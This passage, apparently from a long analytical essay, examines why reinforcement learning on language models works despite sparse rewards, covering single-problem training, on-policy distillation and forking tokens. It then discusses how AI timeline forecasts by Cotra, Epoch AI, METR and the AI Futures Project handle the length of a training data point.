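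*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author at first agreed with Ord, bases its explanation on this difference. A reward for success provides far fewer bits than next-token prediction, but all of them are about success. Most of the bits from next-token prediction concern which words come next, so the parameter changes they cause are mostly noise for somebody who only cares about solving problems. As evidence, the author notes that training a model on its own successful solutions by next-token prediction works less well than using rewards, even though it gives the model a target at every token of the same text. The author offers no measurements and calls the post speculative.

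Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows that uninformative targets can harm a model. The researchers had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answer a set of prompts, then trained it to predict its own answers. Every token was a target, but the answers contained no new information for the model. The gradients would have cancelled out over an unlimited number of answers, but with a limited number, chance differences pushed the model away from where it had started. It got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

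The reward adds its own noise because one score applies to every token of a rollout, including the irrelevant ones, so calling it pure signal goes too far. The blog post acknowledges in a footnote that the signal may vary a lot and that it isn't obvious which of the two kinds of noise is worse.

A pretrained model also has less left to learn. It can already do algebra and sometimes solves the problem, so rewards only have to make the successful approach more common. DeepSeek's researchers say their base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from the rewards, including how to interpret the screen, and needed enormous amounts of play.

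This explanation implies that rewards can't teach a model a skill it never shows, because all its scores would be zero. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by next-token prediction from text that resembles the later tasks. According to the blog post, this makes the model succeed often enough for rewards to be informative and leaves less for them to change. An estimate of the data needed for reinforcement learning is therefore incomplete unless it includes the data that prepared the model for it.

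Developers can also choose problems that the model solves about half the time. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero this success rate automatically, since an equally strong opponent wins about half the games. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% makes each reward about twelve times as informative, which is a large gain but small compared with the ten-thousandfold difference in length between a token and a rollout. This method is also unsuitable for some purposes. A developer who wants a model to succeed more than 99% of the time has to train it on tasks where it rarely fails, so most rewards provide little information.

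Ord expects the shortage of bits to limit the breadth of models' skills. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their developers hadn't known of. Reinforcement learning may produce great skill in the areas that developers select and much less elsewhere. The blog post predicts the same unevenness, but adds that pretraining seems to generalise further only because its text contains so many different tasks.

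### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the set of training problems to one. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Training problems | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average over six tests |
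|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One of the problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before training, the model already gave 12.7 in 58% of its answers. It gave 12.8, which the dataset lists as correct, in only 6%. Training on this slightly wrong answer still improved the model's mathematics.

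The program filled each batch with 128 copies of the one problem and had the model write eight solutions to each copy. That makes 1,024 rollouts per step, or about 1.4 million before the model overfitted. The model then began to mix correct calculations with unreadable text in several languages on the training problem, but its solutions to the test problems stayed readable and mostly as accurate as before. A forecaster who counts problems would count this training as one data point, but by number of rollouts it was a larger experiment than the one with 10,000 problems at Thinking Machines Lab.

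The rewards became predictable long before that. The model solved the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average test score rose by another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540. With another problem, the score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. At a 99% success rate, the 1,024 rewards in a step would still carry about 83 bits in total, so the model could keep learning from its rare failures. Part of the improvement may also have come from a small bonus the training program gave the model for spreading its probabilities over more tokens, which keeps its solutions varied. With that bonus alone and no reward for correct answers, accuracy on MATH500 rose by 27.4 points, almost three-quarters of the gain from training on one problem.

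Much of the gain came from format. The untrained model often failed to put its answer in the form the test required, and practice on almost any problem corrected this. Wang and colleagues found that format accounted for a similarly large part of the improvement from the full set of 1,209 problems. Some single problems, including the one about the sail, raised accuracy by more than the format correction alone. Nearly every problem the researchers tried raised accuracy by 30 points or more. The exceptions were two that the model hardly ever solved, as expected if a model learns nothing from a reward it never receives.

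They had ranked the problems by how much the model's success rate on each had varied during an earlier run. For a larger model, choosing training problems by this ranking worked better than choosing them at random. For the small model, many problems from the middle and bottom of the ranking worked about as well as those from the top.

Training on one mathematics problem also helped a little with school science questions. Accuracy on an easy set rose from 48.0% to as much as 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on an artificial problem designed to combine several subjects gave better results across reasoning tests than training on larger datasets. Training probably produced these gains in untrained subjects by bringing out a general habit that the models already had, such as working step by step to a clearly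 marked answer. If so, the gains don't contradict Ord's expectation of narrow learning, though they seem to.

The choice of model matters here because Qwen models' pretraining included material meant to improve their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Thinking Machines Lab avoided them in some of its experiments for this reason. Wang and colleagues also saw substantial improvements in a Llama model, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. Still, their experiment is better evidence of how little these models had left to learn than of how much a problem can teach.

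### Feedback for each step or token

A program could grade each step of a solution rather than give one reward for the whole rollout. A 20-step solution would then provide up to 20 bits instead of one, and the grades would show where the model went wrong. DeepSeek considered using neural networks trained to grade steps or answers but decided against them for reasoning tasks. During long training, a model tends to find wrong solutions that the grading network scores highly, and retraining that network to prevent this takes compute and complicates the process.

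On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. In ordinary distillation, as in the 2015 speech experiment, the student learns from the teacher's output on given examples. A student that learns only from a teacher's solutions never sees what to do after a mistake the teacher wouldn't make. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own solutions and a stronger model grades each token:

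penalty = log₂ (student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student chose a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave only 0.01, the penalty is 5.6 bits. If the teacher gave it 0.9, the penalty is −0.85 bits, which amounts to a reward. The teacher computes its own probabilities at every position by reading the student's solution once, without writing anything. The solution doesn't have to be finished.

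Thinking Machines Lab compared distillation with reinforcement learning in an experiment where little else differed. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with one reward per rollout, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the trained model's accuracy in fewer than ten steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Each step also took less compute, because the copy could learn from shorter solutions and smaller batches with less gradient noise. Overall, distillation used between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the compute that reinforcement learning did.

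A rollout in such experiments runs to thousands of tokens, so if the saving grew in proportion to the amount of feedback, it would be a thousandfold or more. The measured saving was ten to twenty times smaller. Feedback on every token is evidently valuable, but most of the extra feedback is repetitive or concerns tokens on which the student had nothing to learn.

The copy also learned from a teacher that had already been trained, which a forecaster can't assume will exist. The researchers describe reinforcement learning as a search in which a model finds better strategies by luck. Teaching a known strategy takes much less compute than finding it. The compute used for distillation is therefore a good guide to what it takes to copy an ability into another model, but an estimate for the first model with that ability should also include the search.

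Alibaba reported a similar result for Qwen3. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation from a larger model raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. By 2026 on-policy distillation was widely used. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that developers all justify it by the feedback it gives on every token, and that some do without a separate teacher. Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by self-distillation.

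Distillation also makes the number of problems matter less. Thinking Machines Lab repeated its comparison using a single problem, a limit from calculus, and had the student write 256 solutions in each of 20 steps. After these 5,120 rollouts, the student came close to the teacher's accuracy on AIME. Wang and colleagues had used the same number of rollouts in five steps.

### The few tokens that decide a solution

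The teacher penalises some tokens more than others. In one example, Thinking Machines Lab asked a small model how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the model treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher mainly penalised the tokens that began a mistaken line of reasoning. It hardly penalised the final wrong answer, which followed from what the model had already written.

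The researchers connect these "forking tokens" with the 2025 study *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which attributes the success of reinforcement learning for reasoning to a minority of tokens with high entropy. Entropy, calculated with the same formula as for rewards, measures how undecided the model is before it picks a token. It is 1 bit if the model gives two continuations 50% each, and 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%.

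The gradient helps to explain why such tokens would matter most. As in next-word prediction, it pushes on a chosen token in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability, so the push is fifty times as strong at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. Most tokens in a solution complete a word, copy a number or follow from grammar, so the model is nearly certain of them and the reward barely changes their probabilities.

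If, for illustration, 200 of a rollout's 10,000 tokens are real choices, the reward has to be divided among only 200 decisions, which makes credit assignment much easier than the token count suggests. The data point could then be the decision, a unit between the token and the rollout. Decisions would be awkward to count, because a choice that is open early in training may be settled later. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make.

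### More compute and longer tasks

Few published figures show how a model's abilities grow with the compute used for reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare training a model for longer with letting it write more tokens per answer. To match the gain from a hundred times as many tokens, developers typically needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such increases were possible at first because developers had started with very little reinforcement learning.

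An online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute. The same gain would take roughly a thousand times more compute per answer, according to earlier estimates. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many factors of ten as that, so an equal step would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord presents this as an educated guess. It multiplies several rough ratios, and the one for reinforcement learning comes from only a few models.

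Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objects that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two kinds of spending depend on each other. Reinforcement learning enables a model to make good use of a longer answer, so part of the gain from longer answers is due to the training.

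Longer tasks take more compute even if the number of rollouts stays the same. With a million tokens per rollout, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would contain 5.3 trillion tokens. By the same rule as before, reinforcement learning would then take nearly half as much compute as pretraining, instead of a quarter of one percent. The model might also need more rollouts, since a longer horizon added noise in the digit experiment, or fewer if developers found ways to reward partial success. Ord thinks even a finely graded reward would give only a few useful bits.

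Time can limit training more than compute does. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking each solution took too long, and R1 was not much better than its predecessor at these tasks. The company planned to let training continue while the checks ran.

R1-Zero also allows a rough test of Cotra's formula. With K = 1,700, the formula implies that a model with 671 billion parameters, like R1-Zero, needs about 5 trillion data points. A rollout of 5,000 tokens lasts about half an hour at Cotra's reading speed, which puts it in the medium range of horizons. If all 5 trillion data points were that long, training would take about 25,000 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used about 15 trillion tokens of text and then 5.3 million rollouts, which is about one rollout for every million data points in the formula.

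This favours one of the views Cotra described, in which predicting text teaches a model nearly everything and a little training on longer tasks teaches it the rest. But DeepSeek chose problems whose answers a program can check, and its base model could already solve some of them. For a task that takes weeks and that no model has yet completed, the success rate may start so close to zero that 5 million rollouts would produce hardly any rewards.

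## How later forecasts handle the unit of feedback

R1-Zero learned mostly from next-token prediction, with a little reinforcement learning at the end. Cotra had come to expect roughly this pattern by 2022. That year she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now thought shorter data points might be enough. Other forecasters dropped the horizon from the formula, but they still had to choose a length, either for the text a model must be able to write or for the tasks it must be able to complete.

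### Cotra's shorter horizons

In 2020, Cotra raised her median horizon to several subjective hours because she thought a transformative model might have to learn new skills as quickly as a person. Two years later, she had seen little evidence that anyone could train this ability with less compute than she had thought. But she no longer assumed that the first transformative model had to do almost everything remote workers do, especially in science. She now thought it might be enough to automate most machine learning research and engineering, which would speed up AI progress. Such a model might not need to learn new skills efficiently, and it could help develop later models that do.

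Programming is also well suited to short data points. A great deal of code is public, and companies could add their own code and even recordings of their engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that went into it.

Cotra also gave separate weight to the possibility that scaling a language model to about the size of the brain would be enough. Her short range had a median of 32 seconds per data point, compared with about one second for next-word prediction. She still expected such a model to need some reinforcement learning, but with many orders of magnitude less data than the text it was trained on.

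We can use the formula to estimate how much these changes could matter. Shortening the unit of feedback from 32 seconds to one divides the training compute by 32, and shortening it from 8.8 hours, the median of the medium range, to one second divides it by about 32,000. Effective compute is the computation developers can afford, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, the original forecast had it growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would need 2.7 years to make up a factor of 32 and about eight years to make up a factor of 32,000.

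Cotra didn't shorten the horizon all the way from hours to a second, and didn't say how many of the ten years came from that change. She had also lowered her estimate of the model's size and concluded that computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. The price correction alone moves the forecast almost two years earlier.

### How long a text must pass for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, avoid the effective horizon length by assuming ordinary training on text, with a target at every token. With their method, the Direct Approach, they estimate how well a model must predict text for an expert to be unable to tell its writing from a human expert's. They argue that a model with this ability would be at least as competent as the people it imitates. A model could also be that competent without being able to imitate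 them, just as a program can play Go superbly without playing like a person, so the method gives an upper limit on the compute needed.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows how probable each token would be if a human had written the text, and how probable if the model had. The judge starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the same as adding the logarithm of that ratio to the logarithm of the odds. If the author is human, the average amount added per token is the model's excess loss, meaning its loss minus that of a perfect predictor. So

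tokens needed ≈ ln(required odds) / excess loss in nats per token

Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 nats and the judge wants odds of 10 to 1. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the judge needs about 230 tokens. Odds of 99 to 1 would take about 460.

People are worse at this than an ideal judge because they notice only some of the clues. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown" factor, but nobody has measured this factor reliably. Epoch AI, which built a forecast on the method, polled its staff and used the median answer, 53. With that factor, the human judge in the example would need about 12,000 tokens. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25 nats by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so an ideal judge could identify the model after nine tokens and a human judge after about 500.

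The forecaster must then decide how many tokens of the model's writing should get past the judge. Epoch AI started from the length of an average scientific paper, which is 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens at 500 words a page. But the staff poll gave an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, implying a median of about 21,000.

The table applies Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to several lengths, assuming odds of 10 to 1, a slowdown of 53 and the best division of compute between parameters and data.

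| Text that must pass | Highest excess loss per token | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 560 tokens | 0.22 nats | 10^24 |
| 5,600 tokens | 0.022 nats | 4 × 10^30 |
| 21,000 tokens | 0.0058 nats | 2 × 10^34 |
| 56,000 tokens | 0.0022 nats | 10^37 |

The Direct Approach replaces the horizon with the length of a text, and its compute estimate is even more sensitive to that length than Cotra's is to the horizon. Making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute by about three million, because the excess loss falls only as compute to the power 0.15. The staff's 80% interval for the length of the text therefore covers about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. In Cotra's formula, making a data point ten times longer multiplies the compute by ten, and the medians of her short and long ranges are seven orders of magnitude apart.

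It's also unclear why the length of a paper is the right length to use. At Cotra's reading speed, 5,600 tokens take about half an hour, although the research behind them may have taken months. If the model also had to produce convincing laboratory notes, code and failed experiments, the text would be many times longer, and the estimated compute would rise by many orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu call the choice of length "extremely speculative". They suggest testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where a forecaster could compare the predicted compute with what programs needed. In chess, each move would count as a sample, and 250 moves would cover almost any game.

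Epoch AI used this method to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, and got a median of 2029 with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Because the method gives an upper limit on the compute needed, Epoch moved each estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP by multiplying the gap, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so that 10^32 became 10^30. The early median therefore depends on this adjustment as well as on the scaling law.

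### METR's time horizon

A forecaster can also start from what finished models do and ignore how they learned it. METR measures how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. It fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length, measured in human time, to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure as the task-completion time horizon.

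The results have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length, but two models with the same time horizon can have very different effective horizon lengths. Suppose two models each succeed half the time at translating a program into another programming language, a job that takes an engineer eight hours. On tasks like this, both have a time horizon of eight hours. One learned only by predicting tokens of existing code, so each of its data points lasts about a third of a subjective second. The other learned by translating whole programs and received one reward for every 40,000 tokens it wrote, so each of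 its data points lasts over three subjective hours.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its use of "horizon" differs from Cotra's, but thinks the two are connected. Models practise mainly on short tasks because these take few resources and are easy to grade, which would explain why they do worse on long ones. A developer can't have a model start a company a billion times. Even a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours.

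### Forecasts that extrapolate the time horizon

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicts when an AI could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. Cotra worked out the compute requirement from the brain and the length of a data point. The newer model instead extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length the forecaster thinks such an AI would need, and works out the effective compute at which the trend reaches that length. It also allows for slower growth in computing power, AI speeding up AI research, and time horizons growing faster than exponentially.

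The model doesn't treat training data separately but assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks that treating data separately would probably make the dates somewhat later. Past time horizons already reflect what it took to train models for tasks of a few hours, but they can't show whether feedback on tasks of several months will be much scarcer. Whether the trend will continue therefore depends partly on the old question of what counts as a data point.

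The forecaster also has to choose the target length. METR used one month of work, or 167 hours, as its threshold, partly because new employees need about that long to become useful. In an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, one expert's 80% interval for matching the best human programmers ran from 16 to 4,000 hours. That is a factor of 250, or eight doublings, which would take between two and almost five years at the doubling times of three to seven months that the group considered. Another forecaster's interval reached 1,200 years, because success on METR's tasks might translate poorly to real work.

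The assumed shape of the trend can matter more. The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because someone who can plan, keep records and learn new skills can apply those abilities to a project of any length. According to METR, changing the setting for this acceleration can move the arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing that setting.

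The published dates have moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of programming about three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because it predicted less help from AI in AI research before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier still.

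### What METR says the measure can't show

One of the time horizon paper's main authors later wrote a list of the measure's limits for METR. A four-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can work alone for four hours. It also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every four-hour task, because a 50% success rate is too low for work where mistakes are serious or hard to notice.

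The measurements are imprecise as well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the test set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could reveal its upper limit.

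Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. One estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

Another limit is that a program can check nearly all the answers to METR's tasks. Developers can use any such task for reinforcement learning, so models may have practised on very similar problems. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work that the original paper acknowledged. For example, the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and few punish mistakes. A METR author adds that most projects lasting months require collaboration, so it isn't clear what a time horizon of three years would mean.

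METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models did worse when a task required judgment. METR's staff saw no use in the evaluations that models designed for them, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

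### Did the horizon ranges matter?

In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast and concluded that its horizon ranges had mattered little. He attributes most of its error to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed, based mainly on a study of ImageNet classifiers, that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates for leading models were about 200%. Correcting this, along with smaller errors, raises the yearly growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold.

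These rates make it possible to convert the differences between the ranges into years. The medians for the short and long ranges are 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, a factor of ten million. The time needed to grow by that factor is

years = ln(10^7) / ln(yearly growth)

The result is 12.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 6.8 years at 10.7-fold growth. The table starts from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and keeps each growth rate constant.

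| Range | Median FLOP | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10^31 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Medium | 3 × 10^34 | 19.7 | 10.7 |
| Long | 10^38 | 26.1 | 14.1 |

Correcting the growth rate brings the date for the medium range forward by nine years. Switching from the long range to the short one brings the date forward by 12.6 years at the old rate and by 6.8 at the new one, so the growth rate and the choice of range matter about equally for somebody who has to choose a single range. The trends that Cotra's forecast assumed after 2025 give growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, which widens the gap between the long and short ranges to about 18 years.

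Alexander's claim is correct for the average forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the medium median lies almost exactly halfway between the other two, so removing the short and long ranges hardly changes the average. But those ranges are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is more than half of the twelve-order scale on which he argues they hardly matter. An error in algorithmic progress takes years to grow that large. If efficiency grows 200% a year instead of 30%, the error multiplies by 2.3 each year, reaching a factor of about 4,000 after ten years and ten million in the twentieth.

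He also claims that the "seconds" range is now ruled out, because METR's results show that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. This follows only if the range describes the tasks a finished model can do. In that case, models have mastered tasks lasting seconds without transforming the economy, so transforming it must require longer tasks.

Under Cotra's definition, the short range describes training, so good performance on long tasks doesn't count against it. Testing it would mean training a model with the amount of compute the range calls for and seeing whether the result is transformative. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it reaches about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026, a twentieth of the short range's median. By this rough estimate, developers will reach the median in about 2027. Only the lowest part of the range, with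 data points of about a second, has had anything like a test so far.

### What success on long tasks shows about training

Models that got most of their feedback token by token can now complete software tasks that take people many hours. This can be read as evidence that training with short data points works. If a 12-hour task required 12-hour data points, Cotra's formula would require an impossible amount of training, and developers have evidently managed with far less. R1-Zero fits this reading, because its reinforcement learning used less than one percent as much compute as its pretraining.

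Cotra's 2026 post gives a reason why short training might go even further. People routinely divide a project of several months into parts that take a few weeks, just as a school test with a hundred questions is really a hundred short tasks. They couldn't usefully split the debugging of a single fault this way, because each step depends on the one before it. If models could reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some could manage a long project while others worked on its parts. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

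The same point weakens METR's results as evidence about long horizons. A model that completes a long task made up of short ones may never have had to learn from delayed feedback. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have time horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. A commenter on a forum copy replied that the real horizon of such work might be only days or a week. In searching for security flaws, for example, several people can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would separate work that is merely large from work that has to be done in sequence.

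The recent gains also didn't come from token-level feedback alone. METR's original paper suggested that reinforcement learning based on final outcomes could explain why time horizons had grown faster since 2024. R1-Zero was trained by early 2025 at the latest, so its small share of reinforcement learning is weak evidence of how newer models were trained. If developers have since used many more long rollouts, the newest time horizons partly reflect training with long data points.

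There is less evidence of success where feedback is slow or hard to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can handle. He reports that between June and October, the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. This fits the view that models learn long tasks well mainly where programs can grade them. But real work is also messier and depends more on company-specific knowledge, so slow feedback may not be the cause.

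None of these results tests Cotra's original reason for expecting long data points, because METR's tasks mostly require skills that models already have. In 2022, she said that convincing evidence would be a model that had trained on many video games and could then learn to play a new one decently in a few hours. She didn't count showing a language model two translated sentences and asking for a third, because the model had already learned both languages and a bilingual person would understand the request at once. The success of current models is good evidence that a long task doesn't always need equally long data points, but much weaker evidence that short data points can teach a model how to learn.
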